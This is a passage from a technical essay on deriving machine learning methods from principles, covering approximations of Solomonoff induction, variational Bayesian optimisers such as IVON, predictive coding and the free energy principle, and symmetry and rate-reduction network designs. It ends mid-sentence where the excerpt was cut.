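Each new bit updates only one path through the tree, so the work per bit is proportional to D. Within its class of sources, the method performs exact Bayesian inference, and only D needs tuning. But it can't learn to count, reverse a string, or recognise the digits of pi, because those patterns can't be predicted from a fixed number of recent bits.

Joel Veness, Hutter and three co-authors built an agent on this method in 2011. Their Monte-Carlo AIXI replaces Solomonoff's mixture with context trees that take the agent's actions into account. It samples possible futures instead of searching all of them, and concentrates on the actions that have looked promising so far. They tested it on small mazes, tic-tac-toe, biased rock-paper-scissors, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the board. The agent was not given the rules and had to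 work them out from its percepts and rewards. It learned to play the smaller games well but did not master Pac-Man.

This is a success for derivation, since one design handled all the games and its parts came from the formula for AIXI. But the agent receives only a few bits at a time and works from a limited window of recent history, and the theory doesn't explain how to extend that to images or language. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, write that practical algorithms that scale remain "elusive". They compare the situation to thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a recipe for a modern engine.

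Logical induction addresses a different weakness in Solomonoff's account. His predictor has unlimited time to calculate, so unlike real reasoners, it is never unsure about something that follows from what it already knows, such as a distant digit of pi. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a standard for reasoners who do face this uncertainty. If their probabilities are treated as market prices, no trader with an efficient strategy should be able to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. They also constructed an algorithm that meets this standard. If no efficient strategy can find a pattern in the digits of pi, the algorithm learns to give each possible value of a distant digit a probability of about 10%, long before it could compute the digit.

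By the tests from the opening section, this is one of the better derivations in the field. The principle leads to a complete, new algorithm that any computer could run in principle. But the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, because at each step it has to find prices that withstand a growing number of simulated traders.

### Training a network on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train a neural network to do this averaging. They repeatedly pick a random program, run it, and show the network the output one symbol at a time. The network gives a probability for each possible next symbol, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next symbol. The network isn't told which program produced the sequence, so it minimises its expected loss by averaging over all the programs that fit, weighted by how often they turn up in training. This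 average is the Bayesian mixture. Training is done once, and the network can then predict in a single pass, without anyone computing the average explicitly. Researchers call this amortised inference.

Grau-Moya and colleagues keep the programs computable by limiting their length, running time and output length. As these limits and the number of sequences grow, the training data converge on Solomonoff's distribution. The network's predictions will converge on it too only if the network can represent that distribution and training can find it. The group calls these assumptions unrealistic, so they ran experiments.

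They wrote a tiny programming language with seven instructions, ran random programs in it for 1,000 steps each, and kept at most 256 symbols of output from each program. They compared five kinds of network in three sizes, including transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. Training took 500,000 steps of 128 sequences each, or 64 million sequences in total. The largest transformer had only six layers.

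The clearest result comes from networks trained on data from random context trees, for which context tree weighting is the optimal predictor. On 6,000 test sequences of 256 symbols, the large transformer matched context tree weighting, and the large LSTM came close. This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce Bayesian averaging over a very large set of hypotheses.

The match no longer held when the researchers extended the test sequences to 1,024 symbols. The transformers' predictions deteriorated rapidly after symbol 256, and their errors were often ten times those of the other networks. The LSTMs performed best. Context tree weighting applies the same rule at symbol 1,000 as at symbol 100, so a network that had fully learned the rule would have stayed accurate on the longer sequences. The transformer had learned to reproduce the right answers only at the lengths it had seen.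 The cause may be its method of marking each symbol's position, a design choice that did not come from the theory.

Nobody knows the best possible score for predicting the outputs of random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues used the lengths of the programs to estimate an upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor, and every network's loss was below it. But they describe the bound as rather loose, so this result reveals little about how close the networks came to the ideal. They also tested the networks trained on random programs on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings and adding binary numbers. The transformers gained a little accuracy. This supports the paper's claim that the data contain reusable patterns, but it is weak support for calling what the networks learned "universal".

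Dull training data may be part of the reason, since only about one random program in 5,000 produced irregular output. The group later trained a sampler to imitate the programs behind the more interesting outputs, which raised the share of programs with irregular output from 0.02% to 2.5%. They also proved that the mixture stays universal after this change, as long as every program still has some chance of being selected. They had not yet retrained the networks on the new data when they published.

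Grau-Moya and colleagues used the theory to choose the data and the loss, including where to stop counting the loss when a program's output runs short. Everything else was standard, with existing architectures trained using Adam at a learning rate of 0.0001. Even the improved data depended on a judgement about which sequences were interesting, and Solomonoff's formula gives no criterion for that.

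### What a small gap can cost

A trained network never matches the ideal mixture exactly. In October, Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how much the difference matters. They measure it by η, the number of bits by which the network's expected loss over a whole sequence exceeds the mixture's. In a single environment of complexity K, the total squared error of a predictor with this gap is at most of order

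K + η·2^K

If η is 0.01 and K is 20, the ideal predictor's part of the bound is 20, and the part due to approximation is about 10,500, up to constants. Li and Teng also prove that the bound is tight. For infinitely many environments, some predictor with a gap of η performs this badly.

Their proof shows that the error can be concentrated in sequences that are rare in training. Suppose we alter the predictor so that, after an opening sequence with a probability of one in a million under the mixture, it guesses the next 10,000 bits, giving 0 and 1 equal probability. This opening almost never comes up during training, so the change raises the average loss by at most 10,000 millionths of a bit, or 0.01. But in an environment that always begins this way, the predictor will guess 10,000 times in a row.

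The extra squared error, averaged over environments using their training weights, is at most η ln 2, or about 0.007 in the example. The two results are consistent because an environment of complexity 20 has only about a millionth of the weight, which reduces the figure of 10,500 to about 0.01. A predictor can therefore do extremely well on a broad benchmark and still fail completely in a rare situation, with no sign of the failure in its average loss.

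Li and Teng draw a practical lesson from this. If a family of tasks makes up a share λ of the training data, the extra error on that family is at most of order log(1/λ) + η/λ. With η = 0.01, raising the share from one in a million to one in a hundred cuts the second term from 10,000 to 1, as long as the network trains equally well on the new mixture. This gives a quantitative reason for adding examples of rare but important tasks, which engineers already do. But the bound doesn't identify which tasks are important. It also describes the worst predictor with a given gap, and a real network may spread its errors more evenly.

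Li and Teng also assume that test sequences are no longer than those in training. They leave longer sequences as an open problem, so their work doesn't explain why the transformers failed at 1,024 symbols. They report that they checked and revised all of the proofs after AI tools developed and drafted them.

### When an agent acts on the predictions

The problem is worse for an agent, because its choices determine which predictions it relies on. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends Li and Teng's analysis to this case by adding a factor κ, the largest ratio of how often the finished agent reaches a situation to how often the training data included it. The extra error in one environment can then be of order κ·η·2^K. If some action appears once in 100 tries in the training data and the agent always takes it, κ is at least 100, and the earlier figure of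 10,500 grows to about a million, provided the agent runs long enough to make that many errors.

The two kinds of rarity don't always multiply. The rarity of an environment hurts an agent only once the agent's observations have begun to reveal which environment it is in. Until then, only the rarity of its actions matters.

Planning also tends to lead agents to the gaps, because a planner compares possible actions by their predicted rewards, and an overestimate makes an action look better than it is. These overestimates can go uncorrected when the training data seldom included the action.

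Suwandi shows that, for agents with limited rewards, the error in a plan's estimated value is at most the probability of entering a poorly covered situation plus √(cηln 2/2). Here c is the coverage ratio that counts as poor, and η is the gap in bits between the approximation and the ideal over a whole episode. With c = 100 and η = 0.01, the second term is 0.59, which is more than half the scale if total rewards run from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would require a gap of about 0.00007 bits. AIXI's optimality therefore gives little assurance about an approximation of it unless the builder also knows how small the gap is and how well the training data cover what the agent will do.

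### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Language models also train by minimising log loss over an enormous variety of sequences, so several researchers have suggested that they already approximate the ideal predictor. Grau-Moya and colleagues write cautiously that one could see the models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt as a sign of "a rough approximation". Wan and Mei (2025) claim a proof in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*.

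Their argument uses a predictor as a compressor. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits the model needs to reconstruct it. Wan and Mei treat the compressed text, together with the instructions for unpacking it, as a program that prints the text. The sum of the weights of such programs can never exceed Solomonoff's M(x), since M(x) includes all programs. Training lowers the loss, which shortens the compressed text and brings the sum closer to M(x).

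Each step is plausible, but the conclusion is much weaker than the title suggests. The argument doesn't limit how far below M(x) the quantity remains. It applies equally to a model that counts words and adds one to each count, since that model is also a compressor and compresses better when its predictions improve. Wan and Mei also leave the model's weights out of the program's length by building them into the universal computer. A theory that ignores constants allows this, but for a model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, the constant is more than a trillion bits.

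A further difficulty is that minimising log loss leads towards the Bayesian mixture for whatever produced the training data. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore generated their training data with random programs. For internet text, the ideal predictor is a mixture over the things people write. That mixture may well be more useful than Solomonoff's, but it has no guarantee for every computable source. Suwandi notes that papers comparing language models with Solomonoff induction do not establish that any model in use has the small gap his results require. The coin-toss experiments described earlier are also a warning, because several models still misjudged a biased coin after 100 tosses, even though such a coin needs only a very short program.

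The claim also does poorly as a way to derive a language model's design, because Solomonoff's formula doesn't imply the transformer, Adam, or any particular number of layers. The claim does support using log loss and diverse data, but engineers were already using both.

This approach has produced a few new proposals. Wan and Mei used their theory to argue that the best examples to put in a prompt are those on which the model is least confident, and they report better results in classifying spam, emotions and news, especially with smaller models. But choosing the examples a learner finds hardest is an old idea in machine learning, and it can be justified without Solomonoff's theory. Training on data generated by random programs is a more distinctive proposal. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggested mixing such data into existing large datasets, but their experiments tested only small networks on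 synthetic sequences.

Genewein and colleagues think universal AI theory gives some reason to keep training large predictors and to add planning on top, though they say the arguments are incomplete and inconclusive. They also concede that the theory has arguably not been the main force behind modern AI.

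## The case for deriving learning from Bayesian inference and free energy

Solomonoff's prior covers every program, so no computer can average over it. Other Bayesians let the designer choose the hypotheses, such as the possible weights of a neural network, and focus on how to update beliefs about them when the exact calculation would take too much computing. They update these beliefs by minimising a quantity called variational free energy. Some have used this method to derive optimisers for deep learning. The neuroscientist Karl Friston claims that minimising free energy explains perception and action in every living thing.

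### Turning inference into minimisation

Laplace's calculation for the coin was an example of Bayes' rule. It divided by the probability of the data averaged over the prior, which statisticians call the evidence. For a large network nobody can compute this average, and free energy offers a way around it. The learner proposes some belief q about the hypotheses and scores it by

F(q) = E_q[ℓ(θ)] + KL(q ‖ p)

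The first term is the expected error, where ℓ(θ) is the negative logarithm of the probability that hypothesis θ gives to the data, and E_q means the average over q. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the prior p. It is the average of ln(q/p) under q, and it is zero only when q and p are identical.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, both equally likely beforehand, and the first toss is heads. Three possible beliefs score as follows:

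| Belief in the 80% coin | Expected error | Distance from prior | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.916 | 0 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.223 | 0.693 | 0.916 |

Keeping the prior fits the data badly, and jumping to certainty moves too far from it. The best score belongs to 0.8, which is exactly the answer Bayes' rule gives. Sklaviadis, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Bayesian Learning Rule Beyond KL Geometry*, set out the general identity behind this:

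F(q) = −ln Z + KL(q ‖ exact posterior)

Z is the evidence, here ½, and −ln ½ is the 0.693 in the table. Since Z doesn't depend on q, lowering the free energy must bring q closer to the exact posterior, even though nobody has calculated it. In practice the learner considers only a convenient family of beliefs, such as bell curves, and finds the member closest to the posterior. The remaining gap is unknown, because measuring it would require Z.

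### One rule for many optimisers

Khan and Rue (2021), in *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, turn this into a recipe for learning algorithms. The designer picks a family of beliefs, and the learner moves through it along the natural gradient of the free energy. An ordinary gradient measures a step by how much the parameters change, while a natural gradient measures it by how much the belief changes. Shifting the mean of a bell curve from 0 to 1 transforms the belief if its standard deviation is 0.1 and barely affects it if the standard deviation is 100. For bell curves and many other standard families, the rule takes the form

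λ(new) = (1 − ρ)λ(old) − ρ∇_μ E_q[ℓ(θ)]

where λ stands for the family's "natural" parameters, μ for a matching set of averages, and ρ for the learning rate. From here on, ℓ also includes the penalty that comes from the prior. Taking the gradient with respect to μ spares the learner from inverting a large matrix, which natural gradients usually require.

The simplest case is a single weight whose belief is a bell curve with variance 1 and an adjustable mean m. Since its width never changes, the learner only has to lower the expected loss, and the rule becomes

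m(new) = m(old) − ρ × (slope of E_q[ℓ] at m)

The loss (θ − 3)² from the opening section averages to (m − 3)² + 1 over the bell curve. The slope of this average at m = 0 is −6, so with ρ = 0.1 the mean moves from 0 to 0.6, the same step as in gradient descent.

Averaging over the bell curve doesn't move the minimum of a quadratic loss, but it can move the minimum of other losses. The loss e^θ − θ has its minimum at 0 and rises much faster on the right than on the left. Its average over the curve is e^(m+½) − m, which has its minimum at −½, so the Bayesian learner settles slightly further from the steep side. To recover ordinary gradient descent, Khan and Rue approximate the average by the loss at the curve's centre, which removes the behaviour that made the learner Bayesian.

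If the width can change too, the learner also tracks the precision s, which is 1 divided by the variance:

s(new) = (1 − ρ)s(old) + ρE_q[ℓ″]

m(new) = m(old) − (ρ/s(new)) E_q[ℓ′]

For (θ − 3)², the second derivative ℓ″ is always 2. With ρ = 1, the precision becomes 2 and the mean moves from 0 to 6/2 = 3, the minimum. This is Newton's method, and here it is also exact inference, because the true posterior is a bell curve with mean 3 and variance ½.

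The derivation relates existing algorithms to different forms of belief about a network's weights. Gradient descent corresponds to a learner that never revises its uncertainty, and Newton's method to one that does. Beliefs that assign each weight a probability of being −1 or +1 lead to a known trick for training binary networks. Mixtures of bell curves lead to dropout, which switches off random units during training.

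Adam is harder to derive. Khan and Rue first give each weight its own independent bell curve. They then evaluate the loss at the centre, estimate it from small batches, replace the curvature with the squared gradient, take a square root, make the resulting scale change slowly, and add momentum. In the toy problem, the squared gradient is a poor substitute for curvature. It is 36 at θ = 0 and 0.04 at θ = 2.9, while the curvature is 2 at both points.

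### Reaching Adam from physics

Guo and Bernhard Schölkopf arrive at nearly the same update from a quite different starting point. In mechanics, the Lagrangian is kinetic energy minus potential energy, and a particle follows a path that makes the total of this quantity over time stationary. They postulate a similar quantity for learning:

L = gᵀI⁻¹g/(2P) − V

V is the log-likelihood of the data, g is its gradient, P is the number of weights, and I is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how tightly the data constrain the weights. The derivation matches the first term to the kinetic energy of a particle with mass 1/P, which implies that the weights should move with velocity I^(−1/2)g. Adam and its simpler relative RMSprop approximate this velocity by using running averages of squared gradients in place of I and ignoring interactions between weights.

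The square root that Khan and Rue had to add now seems to follow from the theory, but only with a further assumption about the particle's direction, because matching two kinetic energies fixes only its speed. The form of the Lagrangian is also an assumption, and Guo and Schölkopf leave experimental tests to later work. They also recover Bellman's equation, in which the value of a state is the best available reward plus the value of what follows, but they present that derivation as textbook control theory.

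Like the earlier derivations of Adam, both accounts derive algorithms that already existed. Khan and Rue do not claim that successful algorithms work because they follow from the Bayesian rule. Deriving a new algorithm that performed well would be better evidence for the rule.

### IVON, a new optimiser

The best candidate is IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), which *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) adapted from earlier versions of the rule. IVON keeps a mean and a variance for every weight. At each step it draws a random set of weights from the distribution these define, computes an ordinary gradient at those weights, and moves the means in proportion to the gradient divided by an estimate of the curvature. The same estimate sets the variances, so weights that strongly affect the loss have smaller variances, which represent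 greater certainty.

IVON estimates curvature without computing second derivatives. For a weight with mean m and variance σ², it multiplies the gradient at the sampled value θ by (θ − m)/σ². With the loss (θ − 3)², m = 0 and σ² = 1, a sample at θ = 1 has gradient −4 and gives an estimate of −4. A sample at θ = −1 has gradient −8 and gives an estimate of 8. Their average is 2, the correct curvature. Because single estimates can be negative, IVON adds a correction term that keeps the running average positive.

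Shen and colleagues trained three language models with the GPT-2 architecture on about 49 billion tokens and compared IVON with AdamW, a common version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token:

| Parameters | AdamW | IVON |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 |

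IVON and AdamW took nearly the same time to run. IVON lowered the largest model's loss by about 0.03, but some of that improvement may come from tuning, because the group took AdamW's settings from earlier work and chose IVON's with a grid search on a smaller model.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a network trained with IVON classified 77.5% of test images correctly, compared with 75.2% for AdamW and 76.6% for stochastic gradient descent. Its calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, was also lower, at 0.022 compared with 0.066 for AdamW and 0.038 for stochastic gradient descent. But IVON's figures come from averaging the predictions of 64 sampled sets of weights, which requires running the network 64 times. A single run using the mean weights had an accuracy of 77.3% and a calibration error of 0.035, only slightly better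 than stochastic gradient descent.

Better calibration is still the most consistent benefit. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) compares IVON with AdamW for fine-tuning a model that answers questions about recordings. On three sets of questions, IVON's accuracy ranged from 0.2 percentage points lower than AdamW's to 0.8 points higher, and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. One would hope for better calibration from a method that represents uncertainty about the weights.

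IVON can be unstable outside the large networks its designers tuned it for. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) reports that IVON diverged on 14 of 20 random starts when training a network with 83 weights, even after an exhaustive search for good settings. That result comes from the developers of a competing method.

### What IVON still takes from experiment

The Bayesian derivation supplies IVON's random sampling, division by curvature, and variances, but not everything that makes the optimiser work. Shen and colleagues list several practical tricks, including choosing a starting value for the curvature. Training can become unstable if this value is too small, and performance can suffer if it is too large. They also limit the size of each weight's step when training transformers, and they found that IVON works poorly with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling activity inside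 a network.

Even the amount of evidence can become a setting to tune. The variance of each weight is 1/(λ(h + δ)), where h is the estimated curvature and δ reflects the prior. In ordinary Bayesian inference, λ is the number of training examples. For fine-tuning language models on small datasets, *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) describes setting λ empirically to 500,000. Those runs used 5,000 steps of eight examples each, or at most 40,000 different examples. λ was therefore at least 12 times the number of examples, which makes the learner far more certain than it would be under Bayes' rule.

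The rule has continued to produce new methods. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues, 2025) uses it to derive a decade-old method for reducing noise in gradients, which occasionally computes the gradient on all the data and uses it to correct the gradients from later small batches. Bell curves with a fixed variance give the original method. Allowing the variances to change gives a new version of IVON, and allowing full covariances gives a method that corrects the curvature as well as the gradient. The new version of IVON improved GPT-2 more with each gradient during training, but its extra calculations took up the time this saved.

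Sklaviadis and colleagues replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a broader class of measures that still gives simple additive updates. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite whenever a belief gives probability to something the prior rules out, which excludes some useful families of beliefs whose range shifts during learning. One of the resulting optimisers uses beliefs with hard limits, so it never samples weights far from the current best guess. It was competitive with IVON in experiments up to the size of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. Their work shows that simple updates don't depend on Bayes' rule in its usual form, so the simplicity of the updates isn't evidence for starting from that rule.

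No laboratory is known to have adopted any of these optimisers for its largest models. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the 28 highest-scoring language models on a public index, and every developer of these models that disclosed its pre-training optimiser had used a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. Muon is a newer method that reshapes the updates to whole matrices of weights.

### Predictive coding and local errors

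Minimising free energy can also determine the activity of the units inside a network. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed predictive coding as a model of the visual cortex. In their model, one level of the brain predicts the activity of another, and the errors drive both perception and learning. If each layer predicts the next with normally distributed noise, and the learner keeps a single best estimate of each activity, minimising free energy means minimising the sum of squared prediction errors.

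Consider a chain with an input of 1, one hidden unit x and one output. The first weight is 1 and the second is 2, so the network initially has x = 1 and outputs 2. Suppose the correct output is 4. Predictive coding fixes the output at 4 and lets x settle at the value that minimises

½(x − 1)² + ½(4 − 2x)²

The minimum is at x = 1.8, which leaves an error of 0.8 at the hidden unit and 0.4 at the output. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error on one side times the activity on the other, so the changes are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.72.

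Backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients, sends the output error of 2 backwards through the network and changes the weights in the ratio 4 to 2. Predictive coding also increases both weights, but puts relatively less of the change into the first. If the correct output had been 2.01, the hidden unit would hardly have moved, and the two methods would have given almost identical ratios. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that predictive coding approximates backpropagation under suitable conditions, and later researchers found variants that match it exactly.

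Predictive coding is attractive because every weight update uses only information available next to that weight, as a synapse in the brain would have to. This matters less on ordinary computers, where the network's activity must settle over many steps before each weight update. When predictive coding closely matches backpropagation, it gets the same gradient with more computation. When the two differ, the difference might help or hurt. Yuhang Song and colleagues argued in *Inferring Neural Activity Before Plasticity* (2024) that letting activity settle first can protect what the network has already learned, because the other weights adjust to compensate for side effects.

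The main obstacle has been training deep networks. A correction starts at the output and moves back one layer with each settling step. With a step size of 0.1 and weights close to 1, the first signal to reach a unit ten layers back has shrunk by a factor of ten billion. *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (2024), by Luca Pinchetti and colleagues, found that predictive coding could match backpropagation on fairly small image networks but fell behind on deeper ones. Francesco Innocenti, El Mehdi Achour and Christopher Buckley then trained networks of up to 128 layers in *μPC* (2025) by scaling the weights with a method borrowed from research on how networks train. Their tasks were simple image classification, which is much easier than training a modern language model.

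### From a principle to an agent

Friston's free energy principle extends the idea from networks to anything that maintains itself. It starts with a boundary, called a Markov blanket, that separates a system's internal states from the outside world. Given the state of the boundary, the inside and the outside carry no further information about each other. Friston argues that if such a system persists, its internal states will behave as if they encoded beliefs about the outside and minimised free energy. Active inference adds that the system also acts on the world to bring its observations closer to what it expects.

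This is a long way from an algorithm. To build an agent, someone must choose the possible states of the world, the way they change, the observations they produce, and a family of beliefs. The designer must also choose how far ahead to plan and which observations the agent "expects", since these expectations serve as its goals. Even then, free energy scores a belief about observations that the agent has already made, and a plan concerns observations it hasn't made yet. Active inference therefore usually scores plans by their expected free energy:

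G = −(expected log preference) − (expected information gain)

Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors with equal probability. The agent can open a door, which yields either the prize or nothing, or look at a sign that reveals where the prize is. Either action gives one bit of information, or 0.69 in natural logarithms. The designer sets the preferences at 0.6 for the prize, 0.3 for the sign and 0.1 for nothing. Looking then has a lower expected free energy than opening a door, 0.51 compared with 0.71, so the agent looks first. If the designer instead sets the preferences at 0.1 for the sign and 0.3 for nothing, looking scores 1.61 and opening a door scores 0.16, so the agent opens a door without looking.

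The information term is also a choice. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2021) showed that the most direct extension of free energy to future observations does not reward exploration. Friston's group has derived the usual formula by also assuming that an agent's states will match its preferences in the long run. This assumption may be reasonable, but it means that curiosity doesn't follow from minimising free energy alone.

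In *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) start from curiosity and propose that a perceiver should reduce its uncertainty as fast as possible. From this they derive language models that write out hidden reasoning before they answer, as a special case of a much larger family of designs. Such models already existed, so this derivation again recovers a known design. The improvements they propose to these models would test the theory better, but so far they support it with only one experiment, which they call preliminary.

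### Can the free energy principle be wrong?

Critics complain that the principle is compatible with almost any behaviour. In the example with the two doors, a suitable set of preferences can make either action optimal. An older version of this objection is that an animal that minimises surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that animals don't expect to spend their lives in dark rooms, so a dark room would be surprising to them. Their reply answers the objection, but only by adding an expectation chosen to fit the behaviour.

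Friston accepts that nobody can falsify the free energy principle. He compares it to the principle of stationary action in physics, which is a way of describing systems and makes no predictions until someone supplies a particular Lagrangian. On this view, experiments test particular models of a brain or an agent, so an agent's success or failure would be evidence about the model its designers supplied rather than about the principle. This defence is coherent, but it implies that the principle by itself gives an engineer very little guidance.

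The other main criticism concerns the mathematics. Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai argued in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) that several steps in the published derivations do not hold in general. Friston and two colleagues replied that the critique addressed an early formulation, and restated the conditions under which they think the argument works. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues then examined simple linear systems in *How Particular Is the Physics of the Free Energy Principle?* (2022) and found that the required conditions held only for a very narrow range of parameters. Defenders responded that approximate Markov blankets should be common in large systems whose parts have few connections. Brains may well be such systems, but the result would then hold only approximately.

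None of this affects Khan and Rue's use of free energy, because the mathematical identity they rely on is a theorem about beliefs and holds whether or not Friston is right about living things.

### AXIOM's ten games

Conor Heins and colleagues at VERSES, a company where Friston was chief scientist, built an agent from these ideas in *AXIOM* (2025). It learns to play simple video games from their images, using four connected models. The first divides each frame into objects with a position, colour and size, and the second sorts the objects into types. The third keeps a library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding. The fourth learns to predict the next motion and the reward from the agent's action and the objects nearby.

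Each model starts small and adds a component when its existing ones fit a new frame poorly. The agent later merges components that become redundant. AXIOM updates its beliefs one frame at a time with direct variational formulas, so it doesn't need backpropagation or a store of old frames to replay. It chooses actions by simulating possible futures and scoring them by expected reward and information gain.

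The team tested AXIOM on ten games of its own design and allowed only 10,000 steps in each. It compared the agent with DreamerV3, which learns a neural model of its world and trains inside it, and with BBF, a neural agent designed to learn from little data. The team reported that AXIOM generally earned at least as much reward as these agents, with far fewer parameters. The result is impressive for a method that avoids gradient descent, and AXIOM, unlike most of the derivations above, is a complete new agent.

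The comparison provides less evidence about free energy because AXIOM's designers built in the assumption that the world consists of separate objects that move in simple ways and seldom interact. Their games fit that assumption closely, while DreamerV3 and BBF had to discover such regularities from pixels. Sutton would expect the built-in knowledge to help in small games and hinder in richer ones. It would be more informative to give a gradient-trained agent the same assumptions about objects and motion, then test whether AXIOM still learned faster.

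## The case for deriving networks from principles of representation

AXIOM's assumptions about objects suit simple video games better than they would text. Other researchers start from more general requirements. They ask what makes a good representation and derive an architecture or an objective from the answer. A representation is the vector (a list of numbers) that a network computes from an input and uses for everything it does next. Some of these researchers think it should respect the symmetries of the data, and others think it should compress the data. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, wants the representation of one part of a scene to predict the representation of another.

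### From symmetry to convolution

When an object in a photograph moves left, a network's response to it should move left by the same amount. This property, called equivariance, almost completely determines the design of a layer that only multiplies and adds.

Take a row of n pixels and join the ends, so that a pixel pushed off the right side reappears on the left. A general linear layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output positions:

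y_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j

Now move the whole input one place to the right. Whatever was at position j is now at j + 1, and its effect on output i must now appear at output i + 1. This has to hold for every possible input, so W_(i+1)(j+1) must equal W_ij. The weight can therefore depend only on the distance between the two positions, which gives

y_i = Σ_k w_k x_(i−k)

This is a convolution, the only kind of linear layer that meets the requirement. It reduces the number of weights from 16 to 4 for a four-pixel image, and from 2.5 billion to 50,176 for a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels. Risi Kondor and Shubhendu Trivedi proved in 2018 that a similar result holds for rotations and a large class of other symmetries.

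Real convolutional networks use much smaller filters, often with nine weights each. Symmetry doesn't imply that filters should be small. Designers also assumed that nearby pixels matter most, and they chose the filter size, the number of filters and the depth by experiment. Many networks also keep only every second position after some layers, which breaks the exact symmetry.

### Does built-in symmetry still help at scale?

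The history of image recognition partly supports Sutton's advice against building in symmetries. The vision transformer, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), cuts an image into patches and learns from data how they relate in space. It did worse than good convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet alone, but matched or beat them after pre-training on 300 million images. But it still applies the same weights to every patch, which preserves some of the symmetry.

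Shift symmetry is only approximate in photographs, since the sky is usually at the top, but the laws of physics are exactly the same after a rotation. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with built-in symmetry (equivariant networks) and ordinary transformers to predict how rigid bodies interact. With limited data, the equivariant networks learned more from each example. The ordinary transformers could catch up if they were also trained for long enough on transformed copies of the examples. But with equal computing budgets, the equivariant networks were more accurate at every budget tested.

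*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) goes further and argues that equivariance matters more as networks grow, based on networks that predict the forces between atoms. It also acknowledges that networks without built-in symmetry have done well at protein folding and at predicting the shapes of molecules, and that equivariant layers can be complex and slow. Both studies used problems with exact, known symmetries, so they don't show that symmetry would help a language model. But they are evidence against the idea that more computation always makes built-in structure useless.

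### Measuring a representation by its bits

Yi Ma, of the University of Hong Kong and UC Berkeley, starts from a different property of data. A photograph has millions of pixels, but photographs of real things fill only a tiny, structured part of the space of possible images. Ma and his co-authors think a network should find that structure and represent it compactly. They measure compactness with the coding rate:

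R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/(nε²)) ZZᵀ)

Z is a table whose n columns are the vectors, each with d entries, and ε is the error allowed in storing them. When the logarithm is base 2, R estimates the number of bits needed to store each vector. The determinant measures volume, so R grows as the vectors spread out in more directions.

A low rate alone isn't the goal, since a network could achieve it by giving every input the same vector. The group instead maximises the rate reduction, the saving from coding each class of inputs separately:

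ΔR = R(Z) − Σ_j (n_j/n) R(Z_j)

where Z_j holds the n_j vectors of class j. The vectors' lengths stay fixed, because otherwise the network could raise the score simply by making them longer.

Suppose there are two pictures of cats and two of dogs, each represented by a point in the plane, and ε is 0.5:

| Arrangement | Bits for all four | Bits within each class | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four at (1, 0) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
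| One cat and one dog at (1, 0), the others at (0, 1) | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0 |
| Both cats at (1, 0), both dogs at (0, 1) | 2.32 | 1.58 | 0.74 |

The best score goes to the arrangement that keeps each class tight and places the two classes at right angles.

### ReduNet turns each step into a layer

To turn this objective into a network, the group takes a series of gradient steps that raise ΔR and makes each step a layer. Engineers call this unrolling. Kwan Ho Ryan Chan, Yaodong Yu, Ma and colleagues used it in *ReduNet* (2022), where a vector z in class j changes by

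z(new) = z + η(Ez − (n_j/n) C_j z), rescaled to length 1

Here E = α(I + αZZᵀ)⁻¹, with α = d/(nε²), and C_j is the same expression computed from class j alone. E stretches the directions in which the data as a whole extend least. Subtracting C_j z removes the parts of the vector that don't fit its class.

Suppose the cats lie 30° above the horizontal axis and the dogs 30° below it. With η = 1, one layer moves them to about 38° above and below. Later layers widen the angle further until the two classes are at right angles.

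This derivation determines the form of every layer, and the builder computes the weights from the training data without backpropagation. If the builder also requires shift symmetry, the matrices E and C_j become convolutions. But the builder still has to choose ε, the step size and the number of layers. A new picture has no class label, so the network must estimate its class at each layer with an approximate rule. The group demonstrated ReduNet on small problems such as handwritten digits, but it did not become competitive with trained networks on large image collections.

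### CRATE and the transformer

The group's next network, CRATE, gives up some of this purity. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) adds a preference for sparse vectors, in which most entries are zero, and replaces the classes with a set of learned subspaces U. A subspace is a flat region such as a line or plane through the origin. The objective becomes

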